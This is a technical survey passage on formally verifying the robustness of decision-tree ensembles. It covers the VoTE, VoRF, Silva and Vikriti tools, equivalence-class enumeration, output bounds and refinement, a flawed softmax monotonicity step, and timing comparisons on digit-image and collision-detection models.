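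Rotations need a different approach. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change a pixel at the edge of a pen stroke from black to white while the background stays the same. A single ε large enough to cover that change would let every other pixel change just as much, so the region would contain images that look nothing like the original.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore compute a separate interval for each pixel. They rotate the image in small steps, record the lowest and highest value that the pixel takes, and widen this interval to allow for changes in lighting. In their worked example, a pixel with value 5 takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image rotates. Its interval is 1 to 6, or 0 to 7 with a lighting margin of 1 in each direction. The intervals for all pixels form a box, which they pass to the verifier VoTE.

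They tested small ensembles on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, rotated by 0° to 10° in 1,001 steps, and on 10,000 images of handwritten letters, enlarged or shrunk by up to 10% in 201 steps. In both experiments each pixel could also become up to 2 grey levels darker or 3 brighter. They had doubled the training data by adding randomly rotated or rescaled copies. All the trees in this table have a depth of 5.

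| Task and number of trees | Random forest: accuracy | Random forest: robust | Boosted ensemble: accuracy | Boosted ensemble: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 | 76.6% | 2.8% | 79.6% | 40.9% |
| Digits, 10 | 80.2% | 0.7% | 87.2% | 31.0% |
| Digits, 20 | 83.2% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 20.2% |
| Letters, 5 | 45.8% | 3.5% | 50.8% | 2.2% |
| Letters, 20 | 54.4% | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.1% |

The largest boosted ensemble for letters classified 71.6% of the images correctly but was robust on only 0.1%. No experiment had any vulnerable images, so every misclassified image was also unstable.

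These figures probably understate how well the models cope with real rotations, because the box lets each pixel take its value from a different angle and so contains many images that no rotation could produce. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani don't report how many of their counterexamples are such images. The proofs could also miss some real rotations, because a pixel could leave its recorded interval between two sampled angles. This seems unlikely to matter much with steps of a hundredth of a degree and a margin for lighting, but the method doesn't rule it out.

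Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani add that someone who knows the application has to choose the range. If it is too wide, some of the images no longer resemble the original character, and the model need not classify them the same way.

### Resilience

Verified robust accuracy depends on which inputs are in the test set. Calzavara and colleagues measured this effect by making 100 alternative test sets, in which they shifted every test input slightly at random. They kept only test sets on which the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same. For a seven-tree ensemble trained on breast cancer data, with shifts of up to 0.07, accuracy varied between 94.1% and 95.6%, while robustness varied between 90.4% and 95.6%. The choice of test set alone could therefore change the model's measured robustness by about five percentage points.

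They propose a stricter property, resilience. A classifier is resilient at x if it is robust at x and also stable at every input in a neighbourhood of x, which represents the inputs the test set might have contained instead. The alarm is robust at (0.50, 0.50) for an L∞ perturbation size of 0.15. But if the neighbourhood extends 0.10 in each direction, the alarm is not resilient at (0.50, 0.50), because the neighbourhood includes (0.50, 0.60), from which a perturbation of at most 0.15 can reach the alert at (0.45, 0.71).

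When the neighbourhood and the perturbations are both L∞ boxes, as here, resilience is the same as local robustness with the two sizes added together, which gives 0.25. The two properties differ when the neighbourhood and the perturbations have different shapes. In the experiments by Calzavara and colleagues, for example, an attacker can change only one feature, while the neighbourhood allows small shifts in all of them.

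Exact resilience takes a lot of computation for an ensemble, but a region in which the model is certainly stable gives a lower bound. A seven-tree ensemble trained on RNA data had an accuracy of 77.5%, was robust on 68.6% of the test inputs, and was resilient on at least 61.2%. To check that this bound was not far too low, each test input was replaced with the worst of its 100 shifted versions, which reduced robustness to 64.0%. Resilience cannot exceed that figure, so the true value lies between 61.2% and 64.0%.

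### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues define glitches so as to leave out ordinary decision boundaries, which the output crosses only once. Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in a single feature, with x between the other two and the output f(x) either below the outputs at both ends or above them. Its magnitude is

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|,

which is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the width of the range. For the alarm's glitch at x2 = 0.80, both jumps are 3 and the width is just over 0.10, so the magnitude is just under 30.

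If a model's output can change by at most L per unit of distance, no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2. This is because the jump between x and either end of the glitch is at most L times the distance between them, and the nearer end is at most half the glitch's width away. Tree ensembles have no such L, so their glitches can be arbitrarily steep. A model whose output only rises as a feature increases has no glitches in that feature.

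Chandra and colleagues built a search tool, Vikriti, that encodes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains one copy of the ensemble for each of the three inputs. Its constraints keep all features but one equal across the inputs and require the middle input to get a different class from the two ends. A solver can then look for the glitch with the largest magnitude. The researchers proved that deciding whether a glitch of a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, Vikriti handled many large models, but some searches for the largest glitch exceeded the 5,000-second limit.

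Vikriti found glitches in all 15 models in the main experiment, and in 98 of the 99 features examined in one of them. But the threshold for counting a glitch was very low. The features run from 0 to 1 and the minimum magnitude was 0.001, so a dip of 0.001 in the output across a feature's whole range would count if it changed the predicted class and then changed it back. The totals show that such reversals are common, but not that most are abrupt.

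Searches close to test inputs are better evidence of abrupt reversals. Vikriti found 34 glitches within 0.004 of the 2,200 inputs from the study that reported 258 robustness violations. Another model had 2,352 violations and no glitches, and nearly all of those violations had nearby training examples from different classes. This supports the researchers' claim that searching for glitches instead of violations excludes many expected changes of class. But searching only for glitches also misses failures. A third model had no glitches near its test inputs but had 461 robustness violations, and in 333 of these the nearby training examples all had the same label.

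## How a vast input domain becomes a finite search

If the features are real numbers, the region within ε of an input contains infinitely many points, so a verifier can't check them one by one. But a tree ensemble's output depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree, and there are finitely many ways to pick one leaf per tree. Chen and colleagues therefore check whether any combination of leaves that a single input in the region can reach has values that add up to a different class, which is equivalent to checking whether any input in the region gets a different class.

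This makes the search finite, but it can still take far too long to finish. Its length depends mainly on how many combinations of leaves the inputs can reach.

### Feasible leaf combinations

In the three-tree alarm, trees A and B have two leaves each and tree C has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to pick one leaf per tree. But the thresholds divide the square into only nine rectangles. The other three combinations, one for each leaf of tree C, pair tree A's +1 leaf, which requires x1 to be at most 0.45, with tree B's +1 leaf, which requires x1 to be above 0.55. No input meets both conditions.

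A leaf combination is feasible if its leaf boxes share at least one input, and the inputs they share form an equivalence class. A verifier must exclude infeasible combinations, or it will report failures that cannot happen. In the alarm, the three infeasible combinations have sums of +1, +2.5 and +4, all of which would produce an alert. The first would do so even when x2 is as low as 0.10, so a verifier that included it would wrongly reject the requirement of no alert when x2 is at most 0.70.

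Feasibility is easy to check. Each leaf box has a lower and an upper limit on every feature, either of which may be infinite. The boxes share an input if, for every feature, the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit. For the +1 leaves of trees A and B, the highest lower limit on x1 is 0.55 and the lowest upper limit is 0.45, so no input reaches both leaves. The intersection of several overlapping boxes is also a box, so every equivalence class is a box.

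Chen and colleagues also prove that if every two boxes overlap, then all of them share an input, so it is enough to compare the boxes in pairs. On any one feature, every box overlaps the box with the highest lower limit. Every upper limit therefore lies above that lower limit, and values just above it fall within every box's range. Choosing one such value for each feature gives an input that lies in every box. Not all shapes have this property. For example, the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three. Chen and colleagues' clique method for large ensembles relies on this property of boxes.

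For local robustness in L∞, the region around the input is one more box to intersect. Within 0.10 of (0.50, 0.50), x1 can fall in any of the alarm's three columns, but x2 cannot exceed 0.60, so only six of the nine classes remain. The highest sum among them is −0.5, which proves the alarm is robust there. With a perturbation size of 0.21, all nine classes remain and two give an alert.

### How shared features reduce the number

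A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so an ensemble of B such trees has up to 2^(dB) leaf combinations. For 25 trees of depth 10, the limit is 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, which is more than any computer could list.

The number of feasible combinations can be much smaller if the trees test the same features. Suppose each of 25 trees makes one comparison, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, combinations. If all the trees compare the same feature with different thresholds, the thresholds cut its range into 26 pieces, so only 26 combinations are feasible. If every tree tests a different feature, the result of one comparison doesn't affect the others, so all 33.6 million are feasible.

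Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani based their first verifier on this observation. They expected that in practical applications the shared features would rule out enough combinations for a computer to list all the rest in a reasonable time.

### A single tree is easy to verify

With only one tree, there is nothing to combine. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the exact L∞ robust radius in a time proportional to the number of nodes. The alarm's decisions happen to fit into a single tree with four leaves, which makes a convenient example:

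1. If x2 is at most 0.70, there is no alert.
2. Otherwise, if x1 is at most 0.45, there is an alert.
3. Otherwise, if x1 is at most 0.55, there is no alert.
4. Otherwise, there is an alert.

The algorithm goes down every branch and keeps track of the cost of getting there, which is the largest change that any one feature needs. If the feature's original value already satisfies the condition for a branch, taking that branch adds nothing. If not, the feature has to move to the threshold, and the new cost is either that distance or the previous cost, whichever is larger. When the algorithm reaches a leaf with a different class from the original input, it compares the cost with the lowest one found so far. This lowest cost starts at infinity. (The pseudocode that Chen and colleagues print starts it at 0, which must be a misprint, because it could then never be anything else.)

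From the input (0.50, 0.50), the search goes as follows:

- The branch for x2 at most 0.70 costs nothing, but it ends in "no alert", the class the input already has, so the algorithm ignores it.
- The branch for x2 above 0.70 costs 0.20.
- From there, the branch for x1 at most 0.45 needs a change of 0.05. The larger of 0.20 and 0.05 is 0.20. This leaf gives an alert, so the lowest cost is now 0.20.
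- The branch for x1 above 0.45 adds nothing, and the cost is still 0.20. Of its two leaves, the one for x1 at most 0.55 gives no alert. The other needs a change of 0.05 and gives an alert, again at a cost of 0.20.

The robust radius is therefore 0.20. The algorithm visits each node once and does a fixed amount of work there, so doubling the size of the tree roughly doubles the time.

An engineer could in principle rewrite any ensemble as a single tree and run this algorithm on it. But the single tree may need about as many leaves as the ensemble has equivalence classes, so building it could take as long as checking the classes directly.

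### Why ensembles are hard in general

No known algorithm avoids this growth for every ensemble. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree ensemble has any input that gives a positive sum. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running the ensemble on it, but a method that quickly decided whether such an input exists for every ensemble would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

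The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", such as "a or not b or c". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

The translation gives each variable its own feature and treats the variable as true when the feature is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree with three comparisons and four leaves. The clause "a, or not b, or c" is false only if a is false, b is true and c is false, so exactly one leaf of its tree corresponds to the clause being false. If there are 13 clauses, that leaf has the value −13 and the other three have the value +1.

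If an input makes all 13 clauses true, its sum is 13. If at least one clause is false, the sum is at most −13 + 12 = −1. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive sum exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. This result holds for any distance measure, because finding an input of the other class is hard even with no limit on distance.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles produced by ordinary training could still be easy to handle in practice.

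Some restricted ensembles can be verified quickly even in the worst case. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) considers ensembles of decision stumps, trees with only one comparison. For T stumps and an L∞ region, exact verification takes time proportional to T log T, most of which goes into sorting the thresholds. Each feature can change independently within this region, so the verifier can group the stumps by feature, find the worst total for each group and add the results.

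The same approach works for the alarm, where every tree tests only one feature. Within 0.21 of (0.50, 0.50), trees A and B together give at most −1, and tree C gives at most +2. The highest possible sum is +1, so an alert is possible.

*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact verification is NP-complete even for stumps under every Lp distance with p between 0 and infinity, including L1 and L2. Under these distances, a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others, so the verifier has to find the best way to divide the total allowed change among them. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves picking the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

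### Why a small number of features helps

The 3-SAT translation needs a separate feature for every variable, so it produces hard ensembles only if the number of features can grow. For a fixed number of features, Chen and colleagues prove a better bound. Exact verification of K trees with at most n leaves each and d features takes time proportional to at most the smaller of

n^K and (2Kn)^d.

The first expression is the number of leaf combinations, and the second comes from the geometry of the leaf boxes. Each box has two ends on every feature, so the Kn boxes have at most 2Kn ends per feature. These ends cut the feature's range into roughly 2Kn intervals, and the intervals of all d features form a grid of roughly (2Kn)^d cells. No box boundary passes through a cell, so all inputs in one cell reach the same leaves, and there can't be more feasible combinations than cells.

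The collision models have six features. For 25 trees with 1,024 leaves each, the most that depth 10 allows, the two expressions are

1,024²⁵ ≈ 10⁷⁵ and (2 × 25 × 1,024)⁶ = 51,200⁶ ≈ 10²⁸.

The number of trees is an exponent in the first expression but not in the second, so adding trees increases the first much faster. Going from 25 to 50 trees would raise the first from about 10⁷⁵ to more than 10¹⁵⁰, but would make the second only 64 times larger.

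For 25 trees of this size, the second expression is smaller when there are at most 15 features. For a digit image with 784 pixels, it is about 10³⁶⁹², so the limit is again 10⁷⁵.

A search of 10²⁸ steps is still impossible, but the true number of classes is much lower. Neighbouring leaf boxes share their boundaries, and a tree with 1,024 leaves has only 1,023 comparisons. The 25 trees therefore have at most 25,575 thresholds. The grid is largest when these are spread evenly over the six features, and it then has about 6 × 10²¹ cells. The region around one test input usually covers a small part of that grid, and many neighbouring cells belong to the same class. The number of remaining classes depends on the trained model, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured how long it takes to go through them.

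### VoTE's enumeration method

The first version of VoTE goes through the feasible leaf combinations depth-first:

1. Start with the whole input region as the current box and a running sum of zero.
2. Walk down the first tree. At each comparison, split the current box at the threshold and continue with one of the pieces. If a piece is empty, skip it.
3. At a leaf, add its value to the running sum, and take the box and the sum to the next tree.
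4. After the last tree, the box is an equivalence class and the sum determines its output. If the output violates the requirement, stop and return the class as a counterexample. Otherwise, go back to the last comparison with an unexplored piece.

VoTE saves work by skipping empty pieces. Suppose the current box in the alarm has x1 at most 0.45. Tree B's branch for x1 above 0.55 is then empty, so VoTE skips that branch before reaching tree C, which removes all three infeasible combinations at once. In an ensemble of 25 trees, if leaves from two early trees conflict, VoTE skips every combination that contains both leaves.

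VoTE explores the smaller piece of a split box first. This can't change the verdict, but it may lead to a counterexample sooner. The region is centred on the test input, so the first split leaves that input in the larger piece. If the model classifies the test input correctly, a misclassification is probably more likely in the smaller piece, which is further away.

The method also needs little memory, because it keeps only the boxes on its current path. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) point out in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* that memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees.

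Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani first implemented the enumeration in VoRF, a predecessor of VoTE that handled only random forests. The table shows how long VoRF took to check robustness around the 3,000 test samples in the collision study.

| Random forest | 10 trees | 15 trees | 20 trees | 25 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 10 | 1 s | 11 s | 84 s | 449 s |
| Depth 20 | 3 s | 77 s | 930 s | 5,499 s |

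Going from 20 to 25 trees made verification five to six times slower. At depth 10, the same step multiplies the theoretical number of combinations by 2⁵⁰, so the shared features must have ruled out nearly all of them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also counted the equivalence classes of the depth-10 forests over the entire input domain. The count grew exponentially with the number of trees, but each additional tree increased it by a smaller factor than the one before.

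The number of trees mattered more than their depth. Ten trees of depth 20 took 3 seconds, and 25 trees of depth 10 took 449 seconds. Part of the reason is that a tree of depth 20 could have 2^20 leaves, about a million, but these trees had at most 30,000 because every leaf needs at least one of the 30,000 training samples.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that VoTE took between 1 and 1,637 seconds on collision models with 20 or 25 trees and depths of 5 to 15. It took 285 seconds on the forest of 25 trees of depth 10, compared with 449 seconds for VoRF on the same type of processor. The new search order may explain some of this improvement, but other changes to the tool could have contributed. VoTE took 64 seconds on a boosted ensemble of the same size.

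*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found that verification time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both tree depth and the number of trees. On small or simple datasets, however, verification time had no clear relationship with depth.

### Digit images and the pixel window

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to count the equivalence classes of depth-10 forests trained on images of handwritten digits, but got results only for up to four trees. They stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. The count had grown exponentially up to that point, with no sign of slowing.

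A path through a tree of depth 10 tests at most ten of the 784 pixels, so paths through two different trees often have no pixel in common and can't conflict. If nearly all combinations of paths are feasible, five trees of depth 10 have close to 2⁵⁰ classes, or about 10¹⁵. Checking a million per second would take about 36 years.

To limit the search, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used a moving window of 5 × 5 pixels in their first digit experiment. They placed it in one corner of the image, checked every possible disturbance inside it, and then moved it one pixel at a time until they had covered the whole image. The 759 pixels outside the window keep their exact values, so every comparison that tests one of them has only one possible result, and the disturbed images can reach far fewer leaves. If each pixel either changes or doesn't, the windows allow about 2³⁴, or 17 billion, noisy versions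 of an image, compared with 2⁷⁸⁴ for the whole image.

Even with the window, verification was slow for random forests. VoRF took almost five hours to check a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 on the test set of about 10,500 images. With VoTE, a forest of 50 trees of depth 5 took 21,041 seconds, or nearly six hours, and the researchers stopped verifying larger forests after seven hours. All the boosted ensembles finished, the slowest in 689 seconds.

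The window can reveal real failures, such as a digit that the forest misclassified after a change too faint to see in a single pixel. But it misses any failure that requires changes in two distant parts of the image, just as changing one sensor reading at a time would miss the alarm's alerts around (0.50, 0.50).

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later combined the enumeration with output bounds, which let them verify some of the same models against noise on every pixel. The table gives the share of test images on which each model was robust.

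| Ensemble | Boosted: window | Boosted: whole image | Random forest: window | Random forest: whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 trees, depth 5 | 48.2% | 8.5% | 43.0% | 13.6% |
| 50 trees, depth 5 | 60.2% | 12.1% | 50.2% | 14.2% |
| 25 trees, depth 10 | 66.0% | 16.1% | 74.8% | 25.7% |
| 50 trees, depth 10 | 71.0% | 16.0% | 80.8% | 31.4% |

The window makes these models look 2.5 to 6 times as robust as they are against noise on the whole image. It can also reverse a comparison between models. At depth 5, the boosted ensembles are more robust than the forests within the window but less robust over the whole image, so an engineer who relied on the window would choose the wrong model. Results with the window are still valid proofs for disturbances confined to a small patch. But camera sensor noise can affect every pixel at once, so a verifier that covers it has to rule out large groups of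 leaf combinations without listing them.

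## Sound output bounds and refinement

A verifier can rule out many leaf combinations at once by computing an output bound, an interval guaranteed to contain every output the ensemble gives on a region. If the interval lies on one side of the decision threshold, the class can't change in the region. If the interval contains the threshold, the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and computes a tighter bound for each.

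This approach uses abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 and which is now a standard way to analyze computer programs. The analyzer calculates with simple descriptions of whole sets of values rather than running a program on one input at a time. These descriptions may include values that never occur but must not leave out any that do. For tree ensembles, they are boxes of inputs and intervals of outputs. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, a verifier built explicitly on this theory. VoTE works similarly.

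### Bounding the output

To bound one tree, the verifier finds the leaves whose boxes overlap the region and takes their lowest and highest values. It then adds up the lowest values of all the trees, and separately the highest values. Within 0.10 of (0.50, 0.50), both readings of the three-tree alarm run from 0.40 to 0.60:

| | Reachable leaf values | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | +1, −2 | −2 | +1 |
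| Tree B | −2, +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Tree C | −1, +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Sum | | −5 | +2.5 |

The alarm alerts when the sum is above 0, so this bound is inconclusive. The true outputs in the region run from −5 to −0.5. The upper bound is too high because it adds the +1 leaves of trees A and B, and no single input can reach both.

The calculation takes little compute because it visits each leaf at most once. An ensemble of 25 trees of depth 10 has at most 25,600 leaves, but up to 10⁷⁵ leaf combinations.

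With several classes, the verifier computes an interval of possible scores for each class. A class can't win if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class. In an example by Ranzato and Zanella, class 1 scores between 4 and 6, class 2 between 0 and 2, class 3 between 5 and 7, and class 4 between 1 and 4. Class 3 always scores at least 5, which rules out classes 2 and 4. Either class 1 or class 3 could still win.

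### Why the bounds are sound

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove that the bounds are sound. Let l_b and u_b be the lowest and highest reachable leaf values in tree b, and let x be any input in the region.

1. In each tree, x reaches one leaf. The verifier has included that leaf, so l_b ≤ t_b(x) ≤ u_b.
2. Adding these inequalities for all B trees gives l1 + … + lB ≤ t1(x) + … + tB(x) ≤ u1 + … + uB.
3. If the post-processing step p preserves order, applying it to all three sums keeps the inequalities true, so p(l1 + … + lB) ≤ f(x) ≤ p(u1 + … + uB).

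The proof does not require one input to reach all the highest leaves, so the bound can be loose but still correct. Including an unreachable leaf by mistake would only widen the interval, but leaving out a reachable one could make the bound false.

Step 2 also remains sound under rounding if the verifier adds the trees' bounds with the same precision and in the same order as the deployed model adds their outputs. This holds because, in standard floating-point addition, if a ≤ b, the rounded value of a + c is at most the rounded value of b + c.

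### Softmax does not preserve order

Step 3 depends on the post-processing. A random forest divides by B, which preserves order. The logistic function, which turns a single score into a probability, also preserves order. Many multiclass boosted classifiers use softmax, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state qualifies because it is known to be monotonic.

Their source for this, Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, does prove that softmax is monotone, but in another sense of the word. For any two lists of scores z and z′, they show that

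(softmax(z) − softmax(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the entries in pairs and adding the products. Step 3 needs something different, namely that if no score falls, no probability falls. Softmax can't satisfy this. Its probabilities add up to 1, so raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others.

Suppose two class scores can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. Softmax turns the upper bounds (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), so by step 3 neither class could have a probability above 0.5. But the scores (1, 0) give the first class a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) changes the probabilities by −0.23 and +0.23, and the scores by 0 and 1. The products of each class's two changes add up to +0.23, so the condition Gao and Pavel prove holds here even though the first probability fell.

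The mistake could lead to a false proof of robustness. Suppose a single tree has two leaves, one giving the scores (3, 0) and the other (0, 1). The upper bounds are (3, 1), which softmax turns into (0.88, 0.12), and the lower bounds are (0, 0), which become (0.5, 0.5). A verifier that relied on step 3 would conclude that class 1 has a probability of at least 0.5 and class 2 at most 0.12, so class 1 always wins, even though class 2 wins at the second leaf.

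Comparing the raw sums avoids this. Softmax doesn't change which score is largest, so the verifier can skip it and check whether one class's lowest sum exceeds every other class's highest sum. In the example, class 1's lowest sum is 0 and class 2's highest is 1, so the verifier correctly reaches no conclusion.

Bounding the difference between two classes' scores in each tree can give tighter bounds than bounding each score separately. Suppose a tree has two leaves, which give classes 1 and 2 scores of (3, 2) and (1, 0). The separate intervals, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, overlap, but the difference is 1 at both leaves, so class 1 always scores higher.

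The error therefore affects only conclusions that rest on softmax applied to bounds. It does not affect random forests, single-score classifiers, or exhaustive enumeration, which applies softmax to exact sums. The published robustness figures show little sign of the problem. For five of the six boosted collision models, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report the same robustness with refinement as they had found earlier by enumeration. For the sixth, refinement gives 34.0% and enumeration 33.8%, a difference of about six test samples.

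VoTE may not have computed its bounds in the way the proof describes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used it to check that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. All the random forests passed in a fraction of a second, but the bounds were too loose for the boosted ensembles, and enumeration then took up to 8,750 seconds on the collision models. Applying softmax directly to the sums would have passed every model immediately, because softmax never gives a value outside 0 to 1. VoTE may instead have divided the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator. For two scores between 0 and 1, that gives e/(1 + 1), or 1.36, which is a valid upper bound but too high to prove that the probability is at most 1.

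If a requirement concerns the probabilities themselves, a verifier can correctly bound a class's probability from above by setting that class's score to its upper bound and all the others to their lower bounds, since the probability is highest there. In the example above, this gives 0.73. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds on softmax for verifiers that use convex optimization and applies them to neural networks.

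### VoTE's refinement algorithm

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added refinement to VoTE in 2019. The algorithm starts with the whole region around a test input and does the following:

1. **Bound.** Compute an output bound for the current region.
2. **Check.** Compare the bound with the requirement. The result is "pass" if every output in the bound meets it, "fail" if none does, and "unsure" otherwise.
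3. **Stop or split.** After a pass, this region needs no more work. After a fail, every input in the region is a counterexample, so the search ends. If the result is unsure, take a tree that has not yet split this region and divide the region along that tree's leaf boxes.
4. **Recurse.** Repeat the procedure on each piece.

The requirement holds if every piece passes the check. The check is a separate component, so an engineer can replace it to verify other requirements, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later did for an aircraft collision avoidance system.

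For the alarm with a perturbation size of 0.10, the first bound is −5 to +2.5, and the result is unsure. VoTE then splits the region by tree A:

- Where x1 is at most 0.45, tree A gives +1, tree B can only give −2, and tree C gives at most +0.5. The upper bound is −0.5.
- Where x1 is above 0.45, tree A gives −2, tree B gives at most +1, and tree C at most +0.5. The upper bound is again −0.5.

Both pieces pass, which proves that no input in the region triggers an alert. VoTE computed three bounds and did not have to split the region at tree C's thresholds or check each of the six equivalence classes.

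A perturbation size of 0.21 requires a deeper search. The first output bounds are −5 and +4. After the split by tree A, the piece with x1 at most 0.45 has outputs between −2 and +1, which is still inconclusive. Tree B has only one reachable leaf there, so it doesn't divide the piece further. Tree C divides it into three parts, and the part with x2 above 0.70 has an output of exactly +1. The check fails because any input in that part is a counterexample.

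The algorithm is complete because the bounds become exact once every tree has split the region. All inputs in a resulting piece then reach the same leaf in every tree, so the piece has only one possible output, which can be checked directly against the requirement. The search must end because each level of recursion splits on one tree, which limits the depth to the number of trees, and every tree has finitely many leaves.

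In the worst case, no bound is conclusive until the last tree, so refinement does all the work of enumeration and also computes the useless bounds. The order of the trees also affects how many bounds are needed. If VoTE split the alarm's region by tree C first, both pieces would still be inconclusive, with upper bounds of +1 and +2.5. Each would need a further split by tree A, bringing the total to seven bounds instead of three. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani left the choice of order to future work, and Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani still listed it as an open task in 2023.

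### What refinement achieved in 2019

Refinement was much faster than enumeration on the collision models. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani give these times for checking all 3,000 test samples with ensembles of 25 trees:

| Depth | Boosted: enumeration | Boosted: refinement | Random forest: enumeration | Random forest: refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 s | 1 s | 4 s | 1 s |
| 10 | 64 s | 1 s | 285 s | 1 s |
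| 15 | 576 s | 5 s | 1,637 s | 2 s |

The largest speedup here is about 800-fold. On digit images with noise inside the moving 5 × 5 window, the time for a forest of 50 trees of depth 5 fell from 21,041 to 91 seconds, a speedup of about 230-fold. Boosted ensembles gained less in this experiment. The time for the largest, with 75 trees of depth 10, fell from 689 to 183 seconds.

Refinement also made it possible to verify some models against noise on every pixel. The times below are for the whole test set of about 10,500 images, on an ordinary desktop computer.

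| Ensemble | Boosted | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 trees, depth 5 | 70 s | 7 s |
| 50 trees, depth 5 | 316 s | 851 s |
| 75 trees, depth 5 | 13,239 s | not completed |
| 25 trees, depth 10 | 293 s | 12 s |
| 50 trees, depth 10 | 23,292 s | 7,636 s |
| 75 trees, depth 10 | not completed | not completed |

The forest of 25 trees of depth 10 took 12 seconds to verify, but doubling the number of trees made verification more than 600 times slower. Refinement made it possible to verify considerably larger models, but the time still grew very fast beyond the new size limit.

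Difficulty also varied between images. In one of the slower runs, a single image accounted for 34% of the total time. A small test sample could easily miss such an image and make a verifier look much faster than it is.

Whether boosted ensembles or random forests are easier to verify seems to depend on the verifier and the data. Boosted ensembles were easier in the earlier enumeration results, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found the same with a MILP verifier, which took about ten times as long on random forests. But with refinement and whole-image noise, verification was faster for the random forest in three of the four pairs where it finished for both models.

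### How Silva differs

Like VoTE, Silva bounds the output, checks the bound and splits inconclusive regions by one tree after another, but it explores the pieces in a different order. VoTE goes depth-first, while Silva uses a best-first search that next examines the piece it estimates is most likely to contain a counterexample. This can expose a failure sooner, but Silva has to keep the other pending pieces in memory. If the model is stable in the region, Silva has to check every piece, and Ranzato and Zanella note that the order then doesn't affect the running time.

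Silva's theory also allows shapes other than boxes. Ranzato and Zanella prove that their algorithm is complete if the chosen shape can represent every split exactly. Boxes meet this condition for ordinary trees, which test one feature at each split, because cutting a box at x1 = 0.45 gives two smaller boxes. They don't meet it for a tree that tests whether x1 + x2 is at most 1, because the cut is diagonal. The smallest box around one of the pieces would include inputs from the other side, and the verifier might never reach a verdict. Octagons can have diagonal sides, so they represent such a split exactly. The version of Silva in the experiments uses boxes.

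Ranzato and Zanella claim two further advantages over VoTE: a formal proof of soundness and completeness, and the ability to return counterexamples. The first claim was fair at the time, because Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had left such proofs for their refinement algorithm to future work and did not formalize the algorithm until 2021. The second is doubtful, because Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had already described how VoTE returns the offending equivalence class as a counterexample.

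Silva's own experiments again show how much the hardest inputs affect total verification time. Each input in the Sensorless dataset has 48 measurements of electric drive signals, and each measurement could change by up to 1% of its range. For a boosted ensemble of 25 trees of depth 7, Silva took less than 30 seconds per input on 99.79% of the 10,000 test inputs. The slowest input took almost 23 minutes, about a sixth of the total time. Random forests were generally faster to verify than boosted ensembles on this dataset.

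### Comparing VoTE and Silva

In 2020, Ranzato and Zanella ran both tools on digit images with noise on every pixel and concluded that Silva was faster overall:

| Ensemble | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 5 | 4 s | 8 s |
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 20 s | 11 s |
| Random forest, 50 trees, depth 5 | 576 s | 833 s |
| Random forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 4,353 s | 7,704 s |
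| Random forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 8,289 s | over 7 hours |
| Boosted, 75 trees, depth 10 | 6 s | 116 s |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 147 s | 974 s |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 9,459 s | over 7 hours |

However, each tool verified its own ensembles, which were trained with the same settings but differed because of randomness in training. For forests of 50 trees of depth 5, the reported robustness was 17.8% with Silva and 14.2% with VoTE. Two sound and complete verifiers can't disagree about the same model on the same inputs. Ranzato and Zanella wrote that the reasons for the gap were unclear and that finding them would require a close look at VoTE's source code, but the different models are a simpler explanation.

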